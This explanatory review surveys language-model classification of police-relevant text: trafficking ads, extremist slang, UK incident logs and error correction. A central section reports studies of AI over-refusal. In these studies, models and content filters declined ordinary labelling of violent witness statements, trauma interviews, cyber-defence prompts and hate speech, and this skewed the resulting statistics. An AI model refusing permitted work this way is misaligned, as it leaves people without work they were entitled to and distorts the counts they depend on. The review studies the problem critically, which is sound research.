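In *The Trafficker's Pitch*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify traffickers while they are still recruiting. They collected 85,841 different job advertisements, mainly from Chinese- and Russian-language sites listing jobs in the United States. They labelled an advertisement risky if its phone number also appeared on an escort site, and safe otherwise. Under this rule, 2,816 advertisements (3.3%) were risky.

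The researchers deleted the phone numbers from the advertisements and trained several kinds of classifier on the remaining text. Most scored around 90% on the usual measures, and a system that combined their votes did better. The paper's text gives that system a precision of 99% and a recall of 94% on risky advertisements, but its results table gives a precision of 96% and a recall of 99% without specifying the class, so the system's performance is unclear.

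Prompted models did worse. Gemini was right 63% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 about 80%. Even 80% is unimpressive, since labelling everything safe would score 84% on the larger of the two sets used for the trained classifiers.

To get more examples of risky advertisements, Zhou and colleagues searched the web for other pages with the same phone numbers. Their breakdown by website shows that about 44% of the risky advertisements, before they removed duplicates, came from sites that contributed no safe ones. A classifier trained on these advertisements could therefore do well partly by recognising a website's style or layout rather than deception.

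The classifier could also do well by recognising massage jobs. When the researchers applied the final version to their whole collection, about 87% of the advertisements it marked as risky were for massage work. Such a system might wrongly flag honest massage businesses and miss traffickers recruiting for other work, such as restaurant jobs.

### How far to trust the trafficking labels

A shared phone number is an investigative lead that police use, but it doesn't show that anyone was deceived or coerced. A legal business may advertise on both kinds of site, and a careful trafficker will use separate numbers and end up in the "safe" group.

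Zhou and colleagues had people check 420 of the labels. The reviewers found at least one warning sign, such as vague duties or unusually high pay, in 239 of 250 advertisements labelled risky and 9 of 170 labelled safe. This shows that the labels match what experts consider suspicious wording. It can't show how many of the advertisements led to trafficking, because the reviewers saw only text, and many bad but lawful jobs are also advertised with vague duties and inflated pay.

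Better labels would come from investigations. Freeman and colleagues describe an earlier project that labelled 10,000 advertisements using a database of phone numbers associated with trafficking victims, which is much closer to identifying actual trafficking. Such databases are scarce and contain only the cases that somebody noticed, so a classifier trained on them might learn to find traffickers like those already caught. Until labels from investigations are more common, high scores in this field will mostly measure agreement with proxies for trafficking.

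### Flagging membership instead of danger

Even with perfect labels for in-group words, a detector could flag posts that aren't threats. One sample post in *IYKYK* is full of incel slang but contains nothing threatening. It advises other users to exercise for their looks and health.

De Kock and colleagues asked annotators whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them think the writer belonged to the community. They did not ask about danger. Annotators were to include borderline words, as well as words that had spread from the forum into general use or entered it from elsewhere. A teenager who picked up a term from a meme could therefore trigger the detector.

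Even a detector that identified members perfectly would be poor at identifying threats. More than 97,000 accounts have posted on Stormfront, and presumably very few of the people behind them have attacked anyone. A police force that treated every use of the vocabulary as an alert would spend most of its time on people who hold repugnant views, along with some who study or argue with them. Detectors of whole extremist texts have a similar problem. Every detector in *Beyond the pale* flagged some texts that the researchers judged not to be extremist after reading them closely.

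De Kock and colleagues acknowledge that in-group language often appears in harmless conversation, and they warn that their models could contribute to unjust profiling or to prosecution before any crime is committed. They share the data and models only with verified researchers, and say that predictions should be one part of a wider intelligence process that takes social context into account. These precautions are reasonable, but they depend on the people using the system and don't make the detector better at recognising danger. The radicalisation and urgency tasks come closer to measuring danger, and the best scores were 62.1% on radicalisation and 69.0% on urgency.

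Trafficking researchers are similarly cautious. Freeman and colleagues warn against confusing consensual sex work with trafficking, and their models only link advertisements. Zhou and colleagues say that false alarms could mainly affect stigmatised trades such as massage, and they want a person to review every flagged advertisement before anyone acts on it.

Firoozfar and colleagues point out that vulnerable people use coded language to protect themselves when they discuss sensitive subjects. They propose that one system find the coded expression and show how it hides its meaning, while a separate model or a person judges the writer's intent and the likely harm. This seems better than asking a single classifier to do both, but they have not yet tested whether it improves judgements.

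## Refusals to process violent and abusive text

A language model may refuse to label a victim's statement because it describes a shooting or a rape, even though the statement contains no disguised or coded language. iFLYTEK's Spark similarly refused nearly every fraud message in CPSDbench. Refusals come either from a filter that checks text before it reaches the model or from the model itself, which its developers trained to decline certain requests.

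### Filters in front of the model

Companies that sell access to a model often run a separate classifier on each prompt. Microsoft's rates the prompt as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a rating is too high, the model never receives the text, and the customer's program gets an error code instead of a label. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of models' safety policies, gives an example in which Microsoft's filter blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before OpenAI's o4-mini could answer it.

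An officer who uses a language model to classify a threat has to paste in the threat, and its violent words can trigger a content filter. Filters that grade severity only partly solve this problem. *BingoGuard* (2025) is a moderation classifier with four risk levels. It puts descriptions of violent acts without violent intent at the lowest level and graphic descriptions of violent crimes at the second highest, so a detailed witness statement about a violent crime fits both definitions.

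Moderation filters can flag encyclopedia articles as violent. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran about 3,100 Wikipedia texts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that flags harmful content. It flagged 2.4% of them, and violence was the reason for 81.5% of the flags. The flagged texts included descriptions of television police dramas and a biography that mentioned a fatal car accident.

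One report can also block others in the same prompt. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) put up to 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs into a single prompt. The companies behind two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, rejected many of the longest prompts with an error that did not identify the offending paragraph. The researchers traced the refusals to three paragraphs, all on politically sensitive subjects such as a detained Hong Kong activist. Kimi's filter treated identical prompts inconsistently. A police force that sorts many reports in one prompt to save money could lose all of their labels because of one report.

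Some filters reroute text instead of blocking it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that passed prompts about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, entered 500 ordinary health questions that month, and the filter rerouted 48.6% of them, including 27 of the 30 that contained the word "cancer". Anthropic had put the rate at under 5% of sessions across all uses. An average over all customers is evidently a poor guide to the rate for a customer whose everyday vocabulary overlaps with the filter's targets, as a police force's would with a filter for violence. Rerouting would also split the labelling of the force's reports between two models, according to each report's subject.

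### Refusal learned in training

Models trained to decline harmful requests often learn to decline harmless ones that look similar. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, distinguish the two by what the model is asked to do. Asking for a guide to hacking a government database is harmful, but asking for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" is harmless, because the answer is a word such as "negative". A model that declines the sentiment task is reacting to the quoted sentence instead of the request to label it.

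Maskey and colleagues examined the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B and found that harmless requests the model refused lay close to requests for the same task that it answered. This suggests that the model identified the task correctly but refused because of the sensitive wording.

A police force that runs a model on its own computers to protect personal records avoids the provider's filter but not this learned behaviour.

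### Interviews with survivors of firearm violence

Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues at the University of Maryland encountered learned refusals on a large scale in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (April 2026). They used hour-long interviews, conducted between 2013 and 2015, with 21 Black men who had been admitted to a Washington-area trauma centre with violent injuries. The researchers ran the models on university servers to protect the participants.

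The models were asked to find themes, such as "masculinity" or "feelings on retaliation". They had no fixed list of labels, so this was not classification in the sense used elsewhere in this reference.

A program split most of the transcripts into passages of at most 256 tokens, roughly a paragraph. Llama 3.2 1B or Llama 3.1 8B then listed the themes in each passage. Most of the prompts told the model that it was an anthropologist trying to understand the experiences of gun violence survivors. For the best and worst results from each model, another program grouped similar themes, and the model named the groups. Zhu and colleagues compared the output with the themes that three human coders had found. They ran 118 experiments, varying the model, the prompt and how they split the transcripts.

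On average, the models refused 44% of the requests in an experiment. This share varied greatly between set-ups, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. For some of the men, refusals removed up to 65% of what they had said.

Zhu and colleagues searched the refusals for keywords to find the reasons the models gave. The most common reason was that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. In some replies the models declined to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", and in others they declined to sexualise or objectify survivors. They also refused many passages about sex and race, which were central topics of the original interviews.

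The models almost always refused passages with explicit language, especially those containing one racial slur that the men used without hostility. Many of the men spoke African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against it. They may well be right, but the same passages often contained slurs and violence too, so the experiment can't show how much the dialect contributed. A test of the dialect alone would need matched pairs of passages that describe the same events in African American and standard English.

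The reasons models give for refusing are also weak evidence of why they refused. In the first run of the Wikipedia experiment, GPT-4.1 cited length in 103 of its 166 refusals to repeat an article, but Dai and colleagues found that it repeated many longer articles.

The refusals had little effect on the quality of the themes. The correlation between the share of requests refused and either measure of quality was below 0.2. In the best experiments, the raw lists covered all 11 of the human coders' main themes, though they also had thousands of entries. A theme lost when one passage is refused probably appears in another. But a classifier has to label each report, so a refusal leaves that report without a label.

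However, the 44% figure is a poor predictor of how often a police classifier would refuse. Listing themes requires a model to write about the violence, while classifying a text requires only a label of a word or two. Both models are also small and date from 2024.

### Cyber defenders and hate speech

People who defend computer networks have a similar problem, because they need to use attackers' vocabulary. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending live systems in a US competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%, for an overall refusal rate of 12.2%.

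The models refused 30.5% of prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. The prompts were not matched pairs, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. A program that used the meaning of the whole prompt also predicted refusals much better than one that used only attack terms and claims of authority. The models therefore seem to have reacted more to the general subject than to particular words.

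Telling the models that the work was authorised did not help. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models refuse such prompts more often because attackers falsely claim to be authorised. When they removed these statements from the refused prompts and tried again, the group's overall refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because retrying only the refused prompts can only lower the rate, and some would probably have succeeded unchanged. The highest refusal rate in the paper, 50% for prompts with both attack terms and a statement of authority, appears to be based on about ten prompts.

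The refusal counts are probably also too high, because they include vague answers and advice to consult a professional, and because the automatic detector found more refusals than human raters did. The most encouraging result for police is that the models refused none of the requests to analyse logs, the task closest to sorting incident reports.

Language models can refuse to process hate speech even when asked to make it less hateful. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from posts while keeping their meaning. They used three English collections with about 47,000 posts in total. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one collection to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. These figures include replies that did the task but added moral advice.

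The models refused the more toxic posts more often, and their refusal rate also varied with the target of the hatred. Im and colleagues divided each target's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts, so a ratio above 1 means the models refused posts about that target more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. If a classifier refused posts in the same pattern, a police hate-crime unit using it would undercount attacks on people's nationality or religion relative to attacks on women.

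### Refusal rates of newer models

Few researchers seem to have published refusal rates for the newest models on crime reports. The closest results suggest that outright refusals have become less common. In the Wikipedia experiment, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. In one run in August 2025, GPT-5 refused one of 40 articles on criminal justice, an account of capital punishment in Indonesia, because of its graphic descriptions of violence. Refusals were also rare in Guey and colleagues' simulated emergency calls.

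A low average refusal rate can hide a higher rate on the most disturbing texts. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used a model to label 800 replies to harmful requests as "refused", "complied" or "unclear". Even with these fixed labels, the model's own safety layer prevented it from labelling 34 of the replies (4.25%). A police force would need to measure the refusal rate on its own most disturbing texts.

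### How refusals distort results

Suppose 20 of 100 reports involve violence, and a model refuses to label half of those and no others. Even if it labels the remaining 90 correctly, the measured share of violence will be 10 / 90, or 11%, when the true share is 20%.

More generally, let *p* be the true share of violent reports, *a* the share of violent reports that the model labels, and *b* the share of other reports that it labels. If all the labels are correct, then:

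measured share = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

When *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out, and the refusals only make the sample smaller. When the model refuses violent reports more often than others, the measured share is too low.

What a force does with the ten refused reports also changes the result:

| Treatment of the ten refused reports | Measured share of violence |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 11% |
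| Count them as non-violent | 10% |
| Have people label them | 20% |

Refusals can also distort trends. If the provider relaxed its filter the next year and the model labelled everything, recorded violence would rise from 11% to 20% with no change in crime. Refusal behaviour can change without notice. Dai and colleagues repeated their tests every two weeks and found that GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text rose substantially in August 2025.

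*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) measured this kind of bias in a real classification task. Models were asked to infer race from the names of 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where voters report their own race when they register. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only about half of them, refusing outright for 21% and answering "Unknown" for 29%.

Haiku was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest accuracy of any tool on the voters that tool labelled. But pyethnicity, a conventional classifier trained on voter records, was right about 90.0% of the voters that both had labelled. Haiku had mostly labelled the easier names. It left 75% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. By its labels, the sample was 9.7% Black, when the true figure was 25%. Wrong labels explain part of that shortfall.

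The missing labels also distorted a comparison of voters' ages. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels put the gap at 10.3 years. The pattern of unlabelled voters accounted for 4.4 years of this six-year error. Nearly all of that came from "Unknown" answers, which Haiku gave more often for older Black voters, rather than from outright refusals. "Unknown" answers can therefore bias results as much as refusals if they are more common for some groups than others.

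### Counting refusals

Researchers often delete refusals before they score a model's output, which can hide differences between models. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (November 2026), Kashif, Sadek and colleagues gave three small models prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. The prompts asked, for example, how the model would feel about working with them or whether they should get help with housing. Of the 720 responses, 154 were refusals, all from Llama 3.1 8B.

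Llama refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones in the first set of questions, and 58 and 33 in the second. Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back among the responses and ran seven tools for detecting bias, including word lists and language-model judges. None detected the unequal refusals, because each tool scored one response at a time and the inequality was visible only when comparing refusal rates. Several tools showed less bias against North Koreans than they had without the refusals, because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive.

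Kashif and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but their first search missed 20 of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts because they used a curly apostrophe. Without a correction, the ratio between the two refusal rates in the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

They recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group beside the usual scores. The same would work for police text, with a rate for each type of crime. Somebody would have to read at least a sample of the refused reports to find their true type. Recording filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals also helps, because the two need different remedies. If the example force reported its ten refusals, a reader could at least work out that the true share of violence lay between 10% and 20%.

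Comparing models only on items they all labelled is fair but can leave out the hardest material. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested how well models predict the emotions that images would cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused images of corpses and accident victims, among others, so the researchers compared the models again without the refused images. The new scores do not measure how well any model handles such scenes, which would matter most to police.

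### The case for safeguards

A provider usually can't tell whether the person who enters a violent text is an investigator or an attacker. Anyone can claim authority in a prompt, so a model that accepted every such claim would be easy to misuse. Providers may also reasonably prefer blocking many harmless requests to answering one that leads to serious harm. Adiniaev and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to catch requests that were probably harmless, with a wider margin than for any earlier launch.

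Some tasks also make violent text more violent. Maskey and colleagues count it as harmful when a user asks a model to rewrite a call for bombing civilian infrastructure more persuasively, even though the user supplies the original.

The case for refusing is weaker for classification. A label such as "threat" or "assault" gives an attacker very little, so refusing has little benefit, while a missed threat could lead to a death. But a filter that checks only the incoming text may block the request anyway, because it does not check whether the answer would be harmful.

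### Remedies

Vetted access lets users prove their authority in advance instead of in the prompt. OpenAI checks applicants to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and its filters then refuse fewer requests from approved users for work such as malware analysis. The filters still block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), security companies approved under the programme can also use GPT-5.5 in products for their own customers. A similar scheme for police could cover violent and abusive text, but vetting takes time, and small forces and outside researchers might struggle to qualify.

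Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* says that all customers can change the filters' severity thresholds, but need approval to turn filters partly or fully off. A 2026 answer on Microsoft's support forum says the default settings can block legitimate text that contains personal information, as most police reports do. Loosening the thresholds would not affect refusals that the model learned in training, so a force should find out whether its refusals come from the filters or the model before applying for approval.

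A classifier without a chat layer avoids both problems if the force runs it on its own computers. A fine-tuned encoder cannot write a refusal, though it may misclassify a difficult report. Pipal and colleagues replaced Haiku's missing labels with pyethnicity's, which cut the error in the age gap from six years to about a tenth of a year. However, the share of registered Democrats differed by 53 percentage points between White and Black voters, and the same step increased the error in that figure from 19 points to 26. Filling in the missing labels removed the bias they caused but added more wrong labels.

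The simplest remedy is to send refused reports to people, as *SomaliBench Eval* did with its 34 unlabelled replies. This works well when refusals are rare. If a force receives 1,000 reports a day, a 4% refusal rate would leave staff 40 to read. The 44% rate in the firearm interviews would leave them 440, and the classifier would save much less work. The refused reports would also tend to be the most distressing ones, and the same few staff could spend most of their time reading them.

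## UK police incident logs classified in a secure research environment

British police forces have no reliable count of how many incidents involve somebody who is mentally ill, homeless, or misusing drugs or alcohol. The University of Leeds project page *A New Approach to Measuring Police Involvement with Vulnerable People* cites an official review that put mental ill health at 5% to 9% of incidents, and evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that put it at 20% of police time. These figures measure different things. Such estimates usually rely on tick-box flags or small samples read by hand.

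Relins and Birks tried to get a better figure by having a language model read the logs. The people who wrote the logs weren't trying to deceive a classifier, so the errors Relins and Birks found are a baseline for non-adversarial police text.

### A trial on public records from Boston

Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024) first used the method on American records, in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*. The records were 32,218 short narratives in which Boston police officers describe encounters with the public. The narratives are publicly available and had names removed, so the researchers could send them to commercial models.

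The researchers tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, all now several generations old. The models labelled each narrative positive, inconclusive or negative for four vulnerabilities: mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. Each model labelled each narrative ten times, and the researchers used the majority label.

The smaller Llama model's labels depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With definitions written for human coders, the model, which has 8 billion parameters, labelled 54% of 4,000 random narratives positive or inconclusive for alcohol dependence. With a prompt refined to correct its mistakes, it labelled 5.8% of the same narratives that way.

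Two people with no special expertise then coded 500 narratives, chosen to include extra cases that looked positive. The models were best at ruling vulnerabilities out. When all ten of GPT-4o's labels were negative, the human label was also negative in 98.9% to 100% of cases, depending on the vulnerability. For the two Llama models with refined prompts, the figure was at least 95%. Screening out these narratives could save a lot of reading, because the smaller Llama gave ten negative labels to between 81% and 91% of the random narratives.

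The other labels were less reliable. GPT-4o's unanimous positive labels matched the human ones about 90% of the time for substance misuse and homelessness, but it gave few of them. Its inconclusive labels rarely matched more than 70% to 80% of the time, even when unanimous. The smaller Llama sometimes treated nervousness as a sign of drug use, or counted drinking as substance misuse although the prompt ruled this out.

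Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the two human coders disagreed on 23.6% of the narratives for substance misuse and on 10% to 11% for the other three vulnerabilities.

### Changing only race and sex

Relins and colleagues also tested whether the race or sex of the person described changed the label. They took 100 narratives, each about one identifiable person, and had GPT-4o write 15 versions of each, one for every combination of sex (female, male or unstated) and race (Black, White, Hispanic, Asian or unstated). Every combination of model and prompt then classified all 1,500 versions.

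The effects were mostly small, and few remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest was a 5.4 percentage point difference in how often the smaller Llama flagged alcohol dependence when the person was Asian. GPT-4o was 2.8 points less likely to flag alcohol dependence when the person was Black, and 2.0 points more likely when the person was male. The larger Llama flagged homelessness 2.1 to 3.4 points less often when any race was mentioned than when none was.

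This is fairly good evidence that explicit words such as "Black" or "female" had little influence on these models. It is weaker evidence about indirect clues, such as a neighbourhood or a way of speaking. The test also can't show whether officers describe Black and White people differently. If they do, even a classifier that ignored race completely would pass on that difference. Relins and Birks do not report repeating the test on the model they later trained for the UK logs.

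### Removing every word not on the list

The UK data came from one district of a police force outside the big cities. It consisted of 2,977 logs, covering three months, from the system that control rooms use to send out officers. The force did not tell the researchers which district or which three months.

Before releasing the logs, the force's analysts removed every word that was not on an approved list. This removed 81,098 of 1,181,029 words, or 6.9%. The approved words were the most common ones in the logs. A program listed all the words, and the researchers visited the force to check that the most common ones did not identify anybody.

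An approved list is safer than a list of forbidden names because it removes an unusual surname even if nobody thought to forbid it. But it also removes other unusual words. The name of an uncommon medication might be the only evidence of mental illness in a log, or the name of a local hostel the only evidence of homelessness. Without the original logs, Relins and Birks could not measure how much evidence, if any, the redaction removed.

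Research on other text gives only a rough idea of how removing personal details affects a model. *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (2024) reports that removing them from training data lowered smaller models' performance by less than 2.5% on most tasks. The exception was finding the answer to a question within a passage, which is similar to the UK model's task of picking out quotations.

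Redacted logs can still identify people, because an account of a rare event can reveal who was involved without naming them. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review of health research, describes this remaining risk as hard to quantify and discusses secure data environments as an extra protection. The redacted police logs went into a similar environment at a university, where the researchers could not process them with any outside service.

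### Training a small model without the logs

The secure environment had one graphics card, an Nvidia T4 with 16 gigabytes of memory. In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes up two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters would fill the card and leave no memory for processing text. Relins and Birks instead stored each parameter in 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed for a model of that size to about 4 gigabytes. They estimated that they could run models of up to roughly 12 billion parameters this way.

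The researchers used knowledge distillation to get a small Llama 3 model to follow the prompts. In this method, a "student" model learns from the answers of a more capable "teacher". The teacher was GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. The researchers could not give it the UK logs, so they gave it the public Boston narratives and collected 10,000 worked examples of the classification. They then used LoRA to fine-tune Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on these examples. The 8-billion-parameter model did much better than the other two.

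During training, only the model's answers counted towards its score. The instructions were the same in every example, so a model also scored on them could have improved its score just by learning to reproduce them.

This method makes use of a commercial model without sending it any confidential records, but the student model can also learn the teacher model's mistakes. The mix of training examples may also have taught the student to expect evidence of a vulnerability, since 8,000 of the 10,000 examples came from narratives that contained such evidence, whereas most real logs contain none. However, the Boston models also flagged too much without any such training.

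Relins and Birks do not mention any refusals, even though some of the logs describe self-harm and suicidal people. Training on thousands of completed answers probably helped prevent refusals.

The limited hardware also meant that the model could read only short texts. The researchers split logs of more than 400 words into segments, which affected 576 logs and produced 3,850 segments in total. A log received the strongest label given to any of its segments, so long logs had more chances to be flagged by mistake. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of segments, and these errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about half of logs with 14 segments, the most any log had. The researchers suspect that splitting increased the number of flags, but they could not test this.

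Some police tasks need even less hardware. CREST's *From narratives to insight* describes a small encoder trained to fill in missing fields from officers' short descriptions. Training took less than two hours on an ordinary processor, and the encoder was correct more than 80% of the time. Filling in a field is probably easier than judging from a long log whether someone is mentally ill.

### Five runs, three labels

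The two-step prompts had the model look for quotations and then grade any it found as strong, moderate or weak. Most segments contained no evidence, so they never reached the second step. The limit of two quotations stopped the model from adding marginal evidence to its answer.

Relins and Birks ran the model five times on every segment for each of the four vulnerabilities, which gave 77,000 classifications. They left some randomness in its answers because a label that changes from run to run is a sign of a borderline case.

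All five runs usually agreed when most of them found no evidence, but only about half to two thirds of the time when the most common label was "strong". Some segments got "strong" in one run and "none" in another. "Moderate" was the most common label for only 84 of the 15,400 combinations of segment and vulnerability, and that label was very inconsistent between runs.

The researchers therefore gave up on four grades and used three labels:

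- "No evidence" required at least three votes for "none" and no more than one for "strong".
- "Strong evidence" required at least three votes for "strong" and no more than one for "none".
- "Uncertain" covered everything else, including segments that the model consistently graded as weak.

Repeated runs reveal whether a model's answers change, but the runs are not independent, because a model that misreads a hotel stay as homelessness may do so every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that when runs were moderately correlated, a method that treated them as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true error rate only about half the time.

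### Checking the labels by hand

One person reviewed 250 segments for all four vulnerabilities. The sample included 40 segments in which no run had found any of the vulnerabilities, about 25 per vulnerability with four or five votes for "strong", and many uncertain ones. The reviewer could agree with the model's label, raise it, lower it, or reject the evidence as irrelevant. The table shows how often the reviewer agreed.

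| Vulnerability | "No evidence" | "Uncertain" | "Strong evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 |

As in Boston, the model was good at ruling vulnerabilities out. The reviewer agreed with more than 96% of the "no evidence" labels for mental ill health and more than 99% of those for the other vulnerabilities.

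The "strong" labels were also accurate, except for substance misuse. The reviewer lowered 13 of the 34 "strong" substance misuse labels and rejected 5, so 18 were wrong. The model treated a single instance of drug use as evidence of a longer-term problem, and it confused drugs with alcohol, as the smaller Llama did in Boston.

Most of the "uncertain" labels were wrong. The model flagged hospital visits as signs of mental illness, and it flagged people as homeless because they were in a hotel or had gone missing.

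None of these errors came from disguised text, because the officers and control-room staff who wrote the logs had no reason to hide a hospital visit or a reference to drugs.

### Correcting the estimate for mental ill health

The model found at least some evidence of mental ill health in 876 of the 2,977 logs, or 29.4%. Relins and Birks used the reviewer's decisions to correct this figure by repeated resampling:

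1. Draw 250 segments at random from the 250 reviewed ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate how often the reviewer changed each of the model's labels in this draw, and to what.
3. Relabel all 3,850 segments at random, using those rates.
4. Combine the segments into logs and count the logs with evidence.

They repeated this 10,000 times. The median result was 22.9%, and the middle 95% of results ranged from 19.4% to 26.7%. This range shows how much the estimate depends on which segments happened to be reviewed.

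Applying the reviewer's decisions directly to whole logs is simpler and gives nearly the same answer. Of the 62 "uncertain" segments, the reviewer agreed with 9 and raised 16 to "strong", so 25 contained real evidence.

| Model's label | Logs | Share with real evidence | Estimated logs with real evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 361 | 57 of 57 | 361 |
| Uncertain | 515 | 25 of 62 | 208 |
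| No evidence | 2,101 | 5 of 131 | 80 |
| Total | 2,977 | | 649 (21.8%) |

The researchers' figure is slightly higher, probably because they corrected each segment separately, which gives a long log several chances to contain evidence.

The table also shows that the model wrongly flagged about 307 logs and missed about 80 that contained evidence. The missed logs were only 4% of those the model labelled "no evidence", but 12% of all the logs that contained evidence.

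The correction lowered the estimates for all four vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Before correction | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4% to 26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% to 10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% to 4.0% |

The estimate for homelessness fell by more than two thirds because homelessness is rare in the logs. By the same calculation, the model correctly flagged about 83 logs and wrongly flagged about 207. Those 207 are only 7% of the logs without evidence of homelessness, but they far outnumber the real cases. The problem gets worse as a category gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in a thousand belongs to a category, a false positive rate of 0.1%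 nearly doubles the measured share.

The category names can also be misleading. For alcohol dependence, the model was prompted to pick out extreme intoxication, so the 8.2% includes people who were simply very drunk when the police arrived.

### What the intervals leave out

The intervals depend on the reviewer's decisions being correct, as do other methods. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) describes a method that takes the model's overall percentage and subtracts the average difference between the model's labels and human labels on a checked sample. This works even with an inaccurate model, but only if the human labels are right.

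In the UK study, a single reviewer assessed the model's labels instead of coding the segments from scratch, and may have been inclined to agree with them. Relins and Birks reply that the biggest corrections involved obvious errors, such as hotel stays labelled as homelessness, and that another reviewer would be unlikely to reach a very different result. Their reply is convincing for homelessness but less so for substance misuse, where the two Boston coders disagreed on nearly a quarter of the narratives.

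The choice of segments also adds uncertainty. Of the 131 segments that the model had not flagged for mental ill health, only 40 came from the group with no flags. The other 91 were in the sample because the model had flagged them for something else, such as drinking. Mental ill health is probably more common in such logs, so the correction may add too many missed cases. If the model had missed none, the simple estimate would be about 19%, just below the published interval.

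### What the labour bought

The human review took so much work that it is unclear whether the model was needed. By a standard sampling formula, reading about 430 of these logs at random would give an equally narrow interval for mental ill health, and reading about 850 would do the same for homelessness. A force with a million logs would not need to read many more, roughly 500 and 1,200 respectively, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size.

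Human labels can also be safer than model labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which covers more than 13 million labels from 18 models, reports that 100 human labels prevented false statistical findings better than 100,000 model labels did.

Relins and Birks see the method's main value in larger datasets covering several years or whole forces. A random sample of 500 logs can give a percentage for a whole force, but it is too small to give one for every district and month. The model would make such detailed comparisons possible because it can label every log. Someone would still have to check that its error rates were similar across districts, because otherwise the comparison could reflect differences in how officers write.

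Counting the flags that control-room staff add to logs looks like a worse method than using the model. Staff had flagged 358 logs (12%) for mental ill health. The model classified 121 of these as containing no evidence of it, and 220 unflagged logs as containing strong evidence. When the researchers checked some of the disagreements, the flagged logs were often about prank calls or traffic incidents, while the unflagged ones named mental health conditions or mentioned self-harm. Some flags may be based on information from other police systems, so they aren't necessarily wrong, but they don't summarise what the logs contain.

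### Estimates for a population, decisions about a person

Relins and Birks conclude that their corrected estimates are defensible as rough indications of scale, but that the labels on individual logs "should not be trusted".

Both conclusions can be right because the correction works only on totals. It shows that about 208 of the 515 "uncertain" logs contain real evidence of mental ill health, but doesn't identify which ones. A force can use the total to plan how many mental health nurses to place in its control room, but an officer can't use it to decide whether to refer a particular person to a social worker.

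The researchers gave similar warnings in their earlier work on Boston. In the 2024 preprint, they strongly advised against using such models for decisions about individual cases. In the journal version, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025) call the models unsuitable for case-by-case decisions or operational use "without human oversight", which more readily allows a system in which people check the results.

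Researchers disagree about whether such a system would be safe. In *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop held with British police chiefs and the Home Office in November 2025. They recommend that language models flag, sort and organise information while people decide what it means. Relins and Birks say the error rates they found are a strong reason not to use the labels to flag or prioritise cases, even after several runs.

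The disagreement partly depends on what happens to the logs the model does not flag. If staff read only the 876 logs flagged for mental ill health, they would avoid 71% of the reading but never see the roughly 80 cases the model missed. That may be acceptable in research, but it is much harder to defend if the purpose is to find people at risk. If the flags only decided which logs staff read first, staff would still read about those people, but later.

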